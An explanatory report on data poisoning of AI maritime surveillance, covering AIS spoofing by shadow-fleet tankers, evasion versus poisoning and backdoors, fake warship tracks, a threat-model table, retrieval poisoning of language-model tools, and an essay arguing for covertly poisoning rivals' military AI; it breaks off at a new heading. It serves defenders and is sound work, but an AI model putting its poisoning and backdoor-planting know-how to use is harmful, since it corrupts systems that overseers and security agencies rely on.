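# Data poisoning of AI maritime surveillance: how false vessel data can make illicit shipping look legitimate, and how to detect and prevent it

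## How AI watches shipping, and what it means to poison it

Data poisoning is the corruption of the data from which a machine-learning model learns, so that the model later makes errors an attacker wants. In maritime surveillance, those data are mostly ships' reports of their own positions, and the attacker wants the model to mistake an illicit voyage for ordinary trade. Navies, coast guards, sanctions officers and fisheries monitors all want maritime domain awareness, which means knowing which vessels are at sea, where they are and what they are doing. They use such models because there is far more traffic than people can watch. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) counted 379,416 vessels in a single commercial feed between late November 2024 and early February 2025.

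Falsified ship data is common, but there is no publicly known case of anyone deliberately poisoning a maritime surveillance model. The danger is inferred from how ship data is transmitted, how the models learn, and what attackers have done to similar models elsewhere.

### From the ship to the model

Most of the data come from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system that ships use to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. Its designers in the 1990s intended it mainly to prevent collisions. *AIS Data-Driven Maritime Monitoring Based on Transformer* (2025), a review of the models that use AIS data, sorts the data into three groups. Dynamic information covers position and speed, which change from one message to the next. Static information, such as the vessel's name and type, should rarely change. Voyage information includes the destination port and expected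 time of arrival.

Each message also carries an MMSI, a nine-digit number that identifies the ship's radio station. Software relies too heavily on this number to decide which reports belong together. Kessler and Zorri point out in *AIS Spoofing* that an MMSI belongs to a transmitter, not a hull, and that the country code in its first three digits need not match the ship's flag.

The international convention on safety at sea requires AIS on ships of 300 gross tons or more that sail internationally, on cargo ships of 500 gross tons or more that do not, and on passenger vessels. Some countries, such as the United States, also require it on commercial power vessels of 65 feet or more. Warships are exempt from broadcasting, and most small boats fall below the limits. Vargas Poulsen (2026) estimates in *Ask Global Fishing Watch* that more than 2 million small fishing vessels rarely broadcast. A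 "dark" vessel, one that sensors can detect but that is not broadcasting, is therefore often operating lawfully.

A ship's satellite-navigation receiver computes its position, and the AIS transponder broadcasts that position with the ship's identity by VHF radio. It sends a report every two seconds to three minutes, depending on the class of vessel and its speed. Other ships and shore stations pick up the signal within about 20 to 30 nautical miles, and satellites pick it up far from land. A data provider then merges the received signals into one stream. Spire Global, whose feed Raymaker and colleagues studied, combines satellite and ground reception, and national authorities use the product in their daily work. The American agency NOAA and the Danish Maritime Authority offer free regional data, which makes their archives a natural choice for researchers who need training data.

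An analyst's software then sorts the reports by MMSI and time into tracks. Each track is the time-ordered series of positions attributed to one vessel. The model's input is a track or part of one.

Nothing along this route proves who sent the first message. Kessler and Zorri list four gaps in the protocol:

- A receiver has no means of authenticating the sender, so one transmitter can pass for another.
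- Messages travel unsigned, so nobody can tell whether someone has altered them.
- The protocol has no check on whether a reported position is true.
- Messages carry no timestamp to show when they were sent.

To show what this means for the person watching the screen, they displayed a chart of the Florida coast in April 2024 with about a dozen ships on it. Two were replays of voyages from early 2021, and they looked exactly like the rest. A provider's feed has the same weakness because it records, as Raymaker and colleagues put it, where vessels report themselves to be. Those reports are sometimes invented. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes simulated voyages by a number of ships, some of them military.

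Engineers clean the data before training, mainly to remove noise. Congested radio channels and interference leave gaps and absurd values, so engineers usually set thresholds to discard impossible coordinates or speeds. *AIS-LLM* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2025) filtered a year of Danish traffic this way, dropping reports of speeds above 30 knots, reports from within a nautical mile of the shore, and reports from ships with a moored or anchored status, which left 8,462 tracks for training. Such filters catch a ship that seems to cross the Atlantic in an hour, but not a false track that keeps to a sensible speed in open water. Ships also report their own moored or anchored status, so part of the cleaning relies on unverified information from the sender.

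### Three jobs for a model

The first job is to find tracks that look wrong. Examples in *A Large-Scale AIS Dataset from Finnish Water* (2026) include irregular movements, unauthorised entry into restricted areas and departures from established traffic patterns. Park and colleagues add abrupt course changes and gaps in the AIS signal.

Developers commonly train an anomaly detector on normal behaviour and have it flag whatever departs from that, because there are few confirmed examples of illicit voyages to learn from. Park and colleagues generated the anomalies for their own tests. *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and colleagues, 2026), a review of how to predict equipment failures on board ships, describes the same approach.

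One widely used design is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short summary and then tries to rebuild the original from it. After training on ordinary traffic it rebuilds ordinary tracks well and strange ones badly. Write x for a track, expressed as a list of numbers, and x̂ for the network's reconstruction. The anomaly score is then the size of the discrepancy, typically

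s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

and the system raises an alarm when s(x) exceeds a threshold τ that its operators have chosen. Nowhere does the formula mention smuggling or sanctions. "Normal" means whatever was plentiful in the training data, and this is the opening that poisoning exploits.

*Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) shows how such a detector uses the raw messages. Each track is a run of 50 AIS messages. The model receives the speed, course and heading from every message, and the time, distance and bearing between consecutive messages. Because a working trawler moves differently from a longliner, the researchers also gave each track a context, consisting of the vessel's type and navigational status. They looked up the type by the vessel's identifier in a Global Fishing Watch dataset of more than 114,000 fishing vessels. This method relies on the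 identifier being genuine, so a ship using another vessel's identifier would also take on that vessel's context.

Lowering the threshold τ produces more false alarms, where an innocent voyage raises an alarm, but fewer missed detections, where an illicit voyage raises none. If a detector wrongly flagged one in every hundred vessels in the Spire feed, its operators would have about 3,800 innocent ships to investigate. Operators therefore have good reason to set the threshold high and to welcome any retraining that makes alarms less frequent, but retraining on poisoned data would also have that effect.

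The second job is classification, which means assigning a track to one of a fixed set of categories, such as tanker, ferry or trawler, or fishing versus steaming. Ships already broadcast their type, but the broadcast may be false, so a "cargo vessel" that moves like a trawler is worth investigating. At the US Naval Postgraduate School, Rowe, Lipow and colleagues trained models to recognise ship type from tracks in American coastal waters, and looked for the ten most helpful features of a track. They were worried that an adversary might control part of the input, as AIS allows, so they trained several alternative models on the same data and compared them. Unlike most anomaly detectors, a classifier needs labels, meaning the right answer for every training example. If developers take these labels from the AIS type field, they are relying on what each ship reports about itself.

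The third job is to give each vessel a risk score so that a small staff knows where to look first. Surveillance agencies use "risk" to mean the risk that a ship is doing something illicit, while much of the research literature uses it to mean the risk of collision, which depends on how close two ships will pass and how soon. A score can draw on anomaly alarms, inferred activity, and information unrelated to movement, such as a list of suspect ships.

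Nordic Warden is a risk-scoring system already in use. The Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led military partnership of ten northern European countries, activated it around the turn of 2025, days after damage to the Estlink 2 power cable between Finland and Estonia. Finnish authorities suspected that the tanker *Eagle S* had dragged its anchor along the seabed for nearly 100 kilometres, according to *British-led force to use AI in tracking Russia's shadow fleet* (Ruitenberg, 2025). Russia uses the shadow fleet, hundreds of often badly maintained ships, to get around sanctions. The article cites an S&P Global estimate that the fleet had about 591 tankers.

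According to the UK government's *Joint Expeditionary Force activates UK-led reaction system to track threats*, Nordic Warden uses AI to calculate the risk posed by each vessel that enters one of 22 areas of interest, including parts of the English Channel and the Baltic. It draws on AIS and other sources that the government did not name. Staff have also registered known shadow-fleet vessels in the system to follow them closely as they approach, and warnings go to the member countries and NATO. The register's usefulness depends on how well the system can recognise the ships on it. If the system relies on the identity a ship broadcasts, a listed ship has reason to change that identity, though it would gain much less if other sensors also confirm which ship it is. The announcement does not make clear how much the system relies on broadcast identity.

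Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that monitors fishing, uses a different mix of data. It analyses AIS for vessels that broadcast, and is training models on satellite photographs from the company Planet to find the millions of small boats that seldom do. At a resolution of three metres, a boat five to ten metres long covers only a few pixels, and Vargas Poulsen explains that the detector easily confuses it with sun glint, whitecaps or another boat's wake. The first pass therefore produces a noisy set of possible vessels, each with a confidence score and an estimated length, speed and heading. However, a false radio message does not change what the camera records. Surveillance systems vary a good deal in how much they rely on what ships choose to report, and those that rely on it more are more exposed to false AIS data.

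### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), divides attacks first by whether they occur in training, when a model learns, or in deployment, when it is used on new cases. Poisoning happens in training. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. Evasion happens in deployment, where the attacker changes the model's inputs but not the model itself.

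Suppose a tanker loads crude oil at a sanctioned port. If it broadcasts accurate data, its track shows the port call, the model scores the voyage as suspicious, and an officer reviews it.

Now suppose the tanker broadcasts a false AIS position while it loads, one that places it at an ordinary anchorage several hundred miles away where tankers often wait for orders. The model doesn't flag the false track because it resembles those of the many waiting tankers in its training data. This is evasion, since the model itself works correctly and would flag the true track.

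The NIST definition fits this case a little loosely. Vassilev and colleagues describe evasion in terms of "adversarial examples", inputs that closely resemble the original but change the model's answer, whereas the tanker's false track may look nothing like its true one. The similarity that matters to a defender is that the input is false and the model is untouched. Real evasion also doesn't require much mathematics. In one study that the taxonomy cites, researchers went through 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had mostly made by cropping, masking or blurring images.

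The data provider archives the tanker's false positions along with everyone else's data, and other ships in the same trade add false tracks of their own. A year later, the model's developers retrain it on newer data so that it keeps up with changes in traffic. The false tracks go in as examples of normal behaviour. Then a sister ship makes a similar voyage and hides it less carefully. Last year's model would have flagged the track, but the new model was trained on many like it and raises no alarm. This is poisoning, because the false tracks have corrupted the model itself. A model trained without them would have caught the ship on the same input.

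The amount of false data needed for such a shift depends on the detector, and retraining does not always change a model much. Vassilev and colleagues describe a close parallel in factories and power plants, where detectors look for cyberattacks in the readings of industrial sensors. Because machinery behaves differently as it ages, engineers often retrain these detectors on data collected during operation. Researchers have shown that an attacker can feed in signals from corrupted sensors during this retraining, so that the detector later misses a real attack. Shipping patterns also change with the seasons, freight prices and wars, so the developers of a maritime model have the same reason to retrain.

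The taxonomy also distinguishes availability poisoning, which degrades a model for everyone, from targeted poisoning, which changes its answers in a few chosen cases. In research experiments, attackers used availability poisoning on early spam filters by sending spam full of words from legitimate mail until the filters began to reject good messages. A maritime detector that raised false alarms about half the fleet would be just as useless, but its operators would notice. Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because it barely changes ordinary measures of accuracy. The tanker's owner wants this kind, which Vassilev and colleagues call "notoriously challenging to defend against".

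Poisoning attacks also differ in whether the attacker controls the labels. An attacker who does can mark suspicious voyages as ordinary, so that the model learns to treat them that way. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only the examples and their labels remain correct, so checking the labels won't reveal the attack. Which attack is possible against a maritime system depends on where its labels come from. If the model takes ship type from the AIS message, the sender chooses the label, whereas if ship type comes from an independent registry, the sender doesn't choose it but still supplies the track.

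A backdoor is a poisoned response that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the category they had picked. For the tanker, the trigger might be a rare but innocent-looking feature of a voyage, planted in advance in tracks that the training set labels as ordinary trade. The model would still detect other smugglers and pass its acceptance tests, and would fail only when a ship displayed that feature.

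Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data the model receives in use. This is difficult in many settings but less so with AIS, because the same ship's broadcasts are used for live tracking and then archived for later use. The attacker would still need the false tracks to enter the training set with suitable labels, which is much harder to arrange from aboard a ship than broadcasting them.

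Maritime writers often use "poisoning" far more loosely. In *AIS Spoofing Research Unveils 4 Main Typologies*, the ship-tracking company Pole Star Global calls false AIS broadcasts "a form of stream poisoning" because they degrade a store of data by adding false information to it. Under that definition, any ship that broadcasts a false position is poisoning data, even if no model ever learns from it. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), written for a national-security audience, extends the term to tampering with ready-made models and with the reference sources an AI system consults while running.

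The narrower sense is more useful here because poisoning and evasion need different remedies. A defender needs better checks on incoming reports to counter evasion. Those checks are not enough against poisoning, since the damage may already be inside the model, so the defender must also examine the training data and perhaps retrain the model. From here on, "data poisoning" means corruption of the data a model learns from. A false broadcast that only misleads a trained model is evasion, and one that no model has yet processed is just AIS falsification.

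The tanker's owner lied to get through this year's voyage and may never have thought about next year's model. If so, this was not strictly a poisoning attack, because nobody set out to corrupt the training data, but the retrained model misses as much as it would after a deliberate attack. Accidental poisoning requires no skill or knowledge of the model. It can happen whenever developers train on archived traffic without removing falsified records, and it seems considerably more likely than a planned campaign. It would also be hard to spot from outside, so the lack of public cases is only limited reassurance.

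Deliberate poisoning has happened in other fields, although Vassilev and colleagues consider it difficult in practice. They cite three incidents. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Google's Gmail filter in their favour. And someone submitted near-copies of a piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that pools malware samples, to make the service misclassify the whole family. None of these attackers needed to break into anything, because the developers kept updating their models on material that outsiders were free to send. An AIS receiver also accepts whatever arrives on the right frequency. Whether a maritime model is exposed in the same way depends on whether its developers retrain it on the traffic it monitors. The British government did not specify in its announcement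 of Nordic Warden whether that system is retrained this way.

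## Listing where false data can enter, with the documented cases

Before choosing any checks, a defender needs a threat model, which is a written account of who might attack the system, what they want it to classify as safe, which data they can alter and how much they know about the model. These details determine which defences are worth paying for. For example, a check that catches a smuggler with one transponder may miss a government that runs its own ship registry.

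Hershkovitz lists nation-states, groups aligned with them, criminals, corporate competitors, insiders and people with few resources as plausible poisoners, and argues that the barrier to entry is often lower than for conventional hacking. An attacker may only have to leave corrupted material where somebody will later collect it. A reasonable first draft of this list for shipping has four rows, and the people in the first row aren't attackers.

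| Who | What they want to pass as safe | What they can touch | What they probably know of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crew hiding from attack | Nothing; they want to conceal where the ship is | Their own broadcast | Nothing |
| A tanker or fishing operator | Its own illicit voyages | Its ships' broadcasts, flags, names and paperwork | Which behaviour has led to boardings or sanctions |
| A state protecting a fleet | A whole trade | Many ships' broadcasts, satellite-navigation signals, its own registry, perhaps a provider's feed | A good deal, if it buys the same data and trains a similar model |
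| An insider at a data supplier or developer | Whatever someone pays for | The archive, the labels or the model itself | Nearly everything |

The last column is mostly guesswork because there are no public cases to go on. Keeping the model secret probably gives it only limited protection. An attacker can shift what an anomaly detector learns as normal by flooding an archive with false voyages, without knowing how the detector works. To plant a backdoor, the attacker also has to know roughly how developers turn tracks into training examples and where the labels come from. Even then, an outsider can use the free American and Danish archives to train a stand-in model on much the same data.

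The types of access also differ in how widely they can spread false data. A crew can corrupt its own ship's record, while someone who counterfeits satellite-navigation signals corrupts the record of every ship in range. Someone with write access to a provider's feed can invent ships that don't exist, and a tampered pre-trained model reaches every organisation that downloads it.

### The ship's own broadcast

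Any crew with a transponder can falsify its ship's position, identity, type or destination, and this is by far the best-documented entry point for false data. Lloyd's List Intelligence's *The Secret Lives of the Shadow Fleet* records a significant rise in spoofing incidents during 2025. One hotspot is the Gulf of Oman, where sanctioned and unsanctioned tankers transfer Russian crude to one another. Lloyd's List also describes tankers that are not under US sanctions switching off or manipulating their AIS in Nakhodka Bay, on Russia's Pacific coast, to hide transfers with ships under US sanctions. The cargo then goes to China.

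Some crews falsify their tracks carefully. In late February 2023, four tankers broadcast false tracks in the western Black Sea that SkyTruth (2023), an environmental group that works with satellite data, calls elaborate. The ships were actually hundreds of miles away. Other crews are less careful, as were those of a group of tankers in the same sea in 2026.

The Financial Times broke that story in October 2026, drawing on work by Lloyd's List Intelligence and University College London. According to a summary by the Ukrainian news site h.ua, *12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли AIS-координати* (2026), at least 12 sanctioned Russian oil tankers reported a fixed position while sailing hundreds of miles away. Six of the 12 broadcast two positions at once. On 27 August the tanker *Pirop* appeared on the map both beside the Bosphorus and about 800 kilometres away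 along the Turkish coast.

Investigators inferred a common source from the data. A ship at anchor drifts a little with wind and current, and its reported coordinates drift too, but these tankers repeated exactly the same coordinates, and the false positions all froze at 08:13 UTC. h.ua states as fact that the tankers used identical devices. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Dodge Drones and Sanctions* (2026), a repost of a Korean newspaper's summary, reports more cautiously that Ollie Ballinger, an expert in tracking the shadow fleet, found signs of shared devices and software and raised the possibility of organised manipulation. The cautious wording seems better because, although identical behaviour is good evidence of coordination, nobody has reported inspecting the equipment.

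Some tankers appeared in two places at once because Turkish authorities require ships to transmit their position in the Bosphorus. These tankers briefly switched on their AIS there to send their true position while the false broadcast continued.

This matters when training on the archive, because software that sorts reports by MMSI would give the *Pirop* a track that jumps 800 kilometres and back. Engineers normally remove such jumps, but they have to choose which positions to keep. A rule that keeps the majority could discard the brief true reports and retain the false ones. This is an inference from the reported behaviour, and no published experiment has tested it. The harm may also be slight, because a ship that reports one unchanging position looks moored, and some developers remove moored ships before training.

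A subtler way to introduce false data is for two ships to swap identities. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Fleet Maneuvers Emerge in British Isles Waters* (2026) retells a report in The i Paper of 6 September 2026 about such manoeuvres off the British Isles, known as "handshakes". A tanker carrying sanctioned Russian oil drifts towards a fishing vessel, and the two briefly cross paths and part, having exchanged AIS identification numbers, flags, and ports of departure and arrival. Authorities watching the traffic then see the tanker as the fishing boat. Joshua Tallis of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, said that the ships often meet again later to swap back.

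Gonzalo Saiz Erausquin of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, links the practice to tankers moving from the English Channel, where the risk of seizure is greatest, to waters north of Scotland and west of Ireland. RUSI's *The imitation game* (2026) quotes him saying that AIS manipulation has also risen there, with the aim of confusing "the trackers". A handshake needs two willing crews, which suggests that a second fleet of Russian-directed trawlers may be working alongside the tankers. Even law enforcement agencies are unsure who commands these smaller vessels. The FleetLeaks version names no ships and gives no count, so the practice could be anything from a few incidents to a routine.

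Each time a laden tanker and a trawler swap identities, the archive records the tanker's movements as a fishing vessel's and the trawler's as a tanker's. A classifier trained on those tracks receives two wrong labels. Because the ships are close together when they swap, neither track contains the sudden jump in position that a speed filter would remove.

The Arctic shows how hard it can be to avoid training on falsified data. Lucija Muehlenbachs and Ajornie Taylor, economists at the University of Calgary, are developing an algorithm to predict from AIS data whether a ship is likely to start spoofing within the next few hours. According to FleetLeaks' *Economists Develop Algorithm to Detect Russian Tankers Evading Sanctions in Arctic* (2026), a ship may be loading at a Russian Arctic terminal while its signal places it hundreds of miles away in the Norwegian Sea. Taylor says that the number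 of tankers in the region rose by 396 per cent between 2013 and 2025. A model trained only on the cleaner data of a decade ago would miss much of today's traffic pattern, so developers need recent data, which contains the false positions. The Calgary researchers are looking for spoofing, but a team building a general traffic model from the same archive might mistake a false wait in the Norwegian Sea for a real one.

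### The satellite-navigation signal

GPS spoofing needs a radio transmitter that can override genuine satellite signals across an area, which puts it mainly within reach of states and their armed forces. Any ship's receiver that accepts the false signal calculates a wrong position, so honest crews unknowingly broadcast false data. Defences that look for dishonest ships will therefore miss it. Digital signatures on AIS messages would miss it too, because the signatures would be genuine.

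Researchers have measured this interference worldwide, and it has physical consequences. Cichocki's *Artificial Intelligence in Maritime Cybersecurity* cites the grounding of the container ship *MSC Antonia* off Saudi Arabia, reportedly after someone manipulated its GPS position.

Some of the interference may be meant to shield illicit trade. Dmytro Pletenchuk, a spokesman for the Ukrainian Navy, told a national telethon that Russia first tried the tactic in the eastern Black Sea. According to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, he believes it is meant to confuse Ukrainian monitoring and to protect tankers and their crews from the repercussions of carrying sanctioned oil. An economic purpose emerged later. Pletenchuk speaks for one side in the war, and the motive is harder to confirm than the interference itself.

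If developers retrain a model on the distorted tracks from such an area, it may learn that ships off that coast routinely jump about or sit in odd places, and become less likely to flag either behavior. If they discard the tracks, the model learns little about a stretch of water where illicit loading takes place. Either outcome could benefit a smuggler who did not plan it.

### The provider's feed

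Feed injection means sending false position reports directly to a tracking site, which requires no ship or radio transmission. Some public sites, such as AISHub, accept reports from contributors and combine them into a shared feed. A contributor can therefore add entirely invented voyages or vessels.

The first large case was apparently innocent. Analysts at Global Fishing Watch and SkyTruth noticed groups of sailing boats hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic whose signals had supposedly reached antennas on shore, which typically have a range of about 60 miles at most. The analysts found the boats listed on a website that ran simulated sailing races. Whoever set up the races in 2019 and 2020 had generated realistic AIS positions for each entrant and fed them to a public AIS site. This did not endanger other ships, because it did not affect the radio messages that vessels exchange at sea.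 But the public sites pass their data on to other providers and to subscription services, so the simulated positions could reach customers who did not know about the races.

In the second case, the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter reported that nine Swedish Navy vessels had appeared on AIS as if on manoeuvres south of the Karlskrona naval base on 4 and 5 February 2021. The navy confirmed that the positions were false. Global Fishing Watch obtained the tracks from the AIS data providers Orbcomm and Spire, but at first its analysts couldn't tell them from genuine broadcasts. They then found a pattern peculiar to the false reports in the technical details that AIS messages carry beyond position and identity, and searched a global database for it.

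The search found nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly American and European, with suspected false tracks between 27 August 2020 and 15 July 2021. The analysts compared the tracks of 15 ships from seven countries with satellite images taken at the same moments. In every case where the algorithm had flagged the track, the image showed no ship at the reported position. As a control, they also checked the same ships at times when their AIS looked normal, and each time found a vessel at the broadcast position. This makes the finding convincing because it rules out the possibility that the satellites had missed the warships.

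One of the 15 was the American survey vessel *Bruce C. Heezen*. AIS showed it crossing the North Sea and entering the Baltic between 17 and 23 September 2020. A radar image from 18 September shows two Norwegian trawlers, 35 and 27 metres long, but no trace of the 100-metre *Heezen* nearby. Four days after supposedly entering the Baltic, it was off Virginia, too far to reach in that time. On 17 September, AIS also showed the British aircraft carrier *Queen Elizabeth* about 20 miles off Ireland with five British, Dutch and Belgian warships. A satellite image from that day shows none of the six, and photographs and news articles place them in port elsewhere.

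On 18 and 19 June 2021, the destroyer HMS *Defender* and the Dutch frigate *Evertsen* were docked in the Black Sea port of Odesa, in view of a live webcam, while AIS showed them sailing to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. A few days later, *Defender* actually sailed through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russian forces said they had fired warning shots.

Nobody has established how the false naval tracks entered the data. Shore antennas reported them but satellites did not, which suggests they did not come from real transmissions at sea. One false position near Kiel came through a receiver at Gdynia, more than 300 miles away, though other false positions came through nearby stations. Global Fishing Watch first suspected a single compromised station, but the records came through several, and its analysts now suggest that a simulator program like the one that produced the sailing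 race tracks may have generated them. Feed injection is therefore the most likely explanation for the warship tracks, but it is not certain, as it is for the races.

Both sets of tracks passed through commercial supply chains, and the naval ones were in commercial archives for at least five months before the Swedish report led the analysts to them. It is not known whether anyone trained a model on them. They would have little effect on a global model, because 100 ships are about 0.03 per cent of those in the Spire feed. They could have a larger effect on a model of naval traffic in the Baltic, because warships broadcast only occasionally and a few invented voyages could make up a sizeable part of a ship's record.

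### Registries and declared ship types

Falsifying a declared ship type takes no more access than falsifying a position, but altering a registry does. An owner can file misleading papers, but only the registry's staff, or the state behind it, can change the register itself. Falsifying these data lets an attacker control labels and the links between a ship's past and its present. Developers of satellite-image models sometimes take labels from AIS too, so the same errors enter those models.

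False flags are well known in the Russian oil trade. The British Navy seized the tanker *Smyrtos* in the English Channel in mid-June 2026, and the authorities have since been trying to prove that its Cameroonian flag was false. Owners then quickly began moving to genuine Russian registration. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026) cites a finding by the maritime analytics company Windward that no tanker with a false flag had loaded Russian oil in the previous two months. According to h.ua, more than 80 ships took the Russian flag between July and September, and more than 30 soon received new names, many of them Russian words for gemstones.

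This can damage a training set even if every record is accurate. Global Fishing Watch notes that a ship's MMSI typically stays the same unless the ship changes flag. Eighty changes of flag could therefore split 80 ships' histories in two, leaving the suspicious halves under the old numbers and starting clean records under the new ones. If a ship reports its IMO number truthfully, developers can prevent this by linking its records through that number, which stays with the hull for life. A model that had learned to treat a false flag as the main warning sign would also have become much less useful over the summer, though because of an ordinary change in the world rather than poisoning.

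Lists of suspect ships can also introduce false labels, because they leave some ships out. Windward puts the shadow fleet at 1,229 ships of more than 20,000 tons deadweight, and more than three quarters of them are under American, British or EU sanctions. Developers who label only sanctioned ships as suspicious would therefore mark the rest, up to about 300 ships, as ordinary. Lloyd's List uses a broader definition, which covers any tanker whose deceptive practices suggest that it carries sanctioned oil, but this still misses ships whose deception no one has noticed. Their voyages enter the training set as examples of honest trade, even if no one has tampered with a registry or a list. No published case shows anyone tampering with either to achieve this.

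### Bought datasets and pre-trained models

Hershkovitz argues that governments, militaries and firms increasingly rely on data and models they don't fully control, and that poisoning exploits routine practices such as reusing open-source models and scraping public datasets. An attacker has to contribute to a dataset that others copy, publish a model that others download, or infiltrate a supplier. Tampered data can shift what a model treats as normal. A tampered model may already contain a backdoor, so the buyer could inspect every vessel track in its own archive and find nothing wrong.

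Hershkovitz cites manipulations of Wikipedia and of LAION, a large public collection of captioned images, that showed in 2023 how small changes to widely copied sources could enter the training data of language and image models. There is no public case of this happening to a pre-trained maritime model. The risk from purchased ship data is better documented, because the simulated yachts spread from a public site to paying subscribers, though they had no known effect on a model.

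Hershkovitz also warns of dormant poisoning, which stays hidden until a crisis or trigger activates it, so a buyer's tests may not reveal it. Tracing the data is also difficult, because a message may have been sold several times between the receiver that logged it and the maritime agency, and the agency's supplier may not know where it came from.

### Text that language-model tools retrieve

Some AI tools answer questions by searching documents or the web and passing the results to a language model. An analyst might use one to profile a tanker's owner, insurer and recent movements. Anyone who can publish a web page can try to influence the answer. Hershkovitz describes a Russian-linked operation, the Pravda Network, that places manipulated content in open sources, including Wikipedia's language editions, where developers may scrape it for training or a search tool may retrieve it.

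No published maritime case involves such a tool, but false text that could mislead one exists. Insurance Journal's *Sanctioned Russian Oil Ships Using Fake Insurance, Ukraine Says* (2026) reports on documents that Ukraine's foreign intelligence service obtained and Bloomberg saw. They show that a firm called Seaguard P&I issued an insurance certificate for the *Paz*, a tanker under American, British and EU sanctions. Ukrainian intelligence found no such company in Germany, where the firm claims to be based, and the address on its certificate and website belongs to a block of flats. A tool that relied on the website alone might well record the *Paz* as insured.

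Repetition is another hazard, even when no one intends to deceive. The account of the 12 Black Sea tankers spread from one Financial Times story through Ukrainian, Korean and other outlets, and then through sites that reposted them. A tool that counts matching pages could treat one investigation as half a dozen independent confirmations. Errors also spread this way. The FleetLeaks repost, for example, misnames Bridget Diakun, an analyst at Lloyd's List Intelligence, as "Brigitte Diaconu".

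A false page that misleads a tool only at the moment of use is closer to evasion than to poisoning. It becomes poisoning if staff save the tool's answers and later use them as training labels. An agency creates this risk if it lets a language model fill in ship profiles and then trains a risk model on them.

### What the falsifiers wanted

All these cases have explanations that don't involve machine learning. Tallis says the shadow fleet's ultimate goal is to avoid being boarded. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for more resilient navigation systems, also cites fishing crews who want to work illegally in another country's waters and activists who used false positions to draw a 65-kilometre pro-war "Z" in the Black Sea.

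Many crews in the Black Sea have a more pressing reason to send false data, which is to mislead anyone trying to attack them now. Ukraine said in late September 2026 that it had hit more than 300 Russian vessels in 11 weeks. Most of the tankers in the October investigation carried nets and metal structures to stop drones. Diakun called the double broadcasts new behaviour for sanctioned tankers in the area, and thought they were probably part of a wider Russian effort to protect shipping from Ukrainian attacks and tougher EU measures.

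Ships can also change their real routes to avoid attack, which makes honest and false data harder to tell apart. Insurance Journal's *Russian Oil Tankers Cleave to Turkish Coast to Cut Drone Risks* (2025) describes at least two tankers that left the Russian port of Novorossiysk and apparently followed the coasts of Georgia and Turkey to the Bosphorus. The detour adds about 350 miles, or 70 per cent, to the voyage. It might reduce the danger from sea drones, but the article allows that the reported positions could be false. A retrained model should treat the coastal route as normal only if the ships really took it, and the AIS track alone may not show whether they did.

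The naval tracks are the hardest to explain by immediate gain, because the warships were elsewhere and did not benefit. The false segments were carefully placed, mostly near ports and in crowded waters, where a warship would be expected to broadcast. Some showed NATO and allied warships entering Russian or disputed waters, which would be useful as propaganda. Global Fishing Watch suggests that others could have been a test of whether realistic false positions would be accepted as real, or an attempt to create distrust among users of public tracking sites. Someone planning to poison an AI model might also start with such a test, but nothing in the evidence points to an interest in models, and propaganda explains the tracks at least as well.

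Some of this falsification is coordinated, but none of the known cases shows intent to corrupt a model's training. Ships with nothing to hide broadcasting the same false pattern for months, up to a known retraining date, would suggest deliberate poisoning more strongly. No one has published evidence of this, and it isn't clear that anyone has looked for it.

### The argument for poisoning rivals' models

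In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should covertly corrupt the training data of adversaries' military AI, especially reconnaissance and targeting systems. These are his personal views, and the institute, part of the US Military Academy at West Point, doesn't endorse them.

Conti argues that data poisoning could lawfully begin in peacetime under Title 50 of the US Code, which allows covert action to influence military conditions abroad if the president formally authorises it and Congress receives notice. The law of armed conflict would not strictly apply then, but Conti would still follow its principles by targeting only military systems, limiting harm to civilians and requiring a concrete military advantage.

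Conti's strategic argument is that poisoning is relatively cheap while finding and repairing it is expensive, and that even a suspicion of it might push an adversary back to slower human decisions. The essay's technical claims are more modest than its title. Conti concedes that corrupted training data would not guarantee a misidentification and might only make one statistically more likely.

Conti raises several of the obvious objections. An adversary might keep using a damaged system, kill civilians with it and then blame the United States. Wider use of data poisoning could erode trust in AI everywhere. Rivals could also respond in kind, and Conti considers the United States particularly exposed because its military relies on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived datasets. Conti accepts these risks for the sake of national security. The last risk is the most awkward for maritime surveillance,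 since agencies that buy commercial AIS data also depend on outside sources.

The essay asserts that adversaries are actively developing such attacks, but it gives no example of a state carrying one out and doesn't discuss ship tracking. Writing on maritime security also lacks examples. Blough and Romero (2024), of the security firm Mandiant, warn that attackers could manipulate AIS data to make a ship look legitimate, or poison the training data of models that detect cyberattacks, but they cite no case of either. Cichocki's review likewise lists data poisoning among the weaknesses of maritime AI.

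Conti's choice of method should still affect a threat model. The essay argues that the surest way in is through a compromised engineer or a recruited source with direct access to a laboratory, a contractor or a store of training data. Such an attacker could poison a ship-tracking model without falsifying any AIS broadcasts, so an agency that monitors only radio traffic would miss the entry point in the bottom row of the table.

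## Estimating how poisoned traffic shifts an anomaly detector

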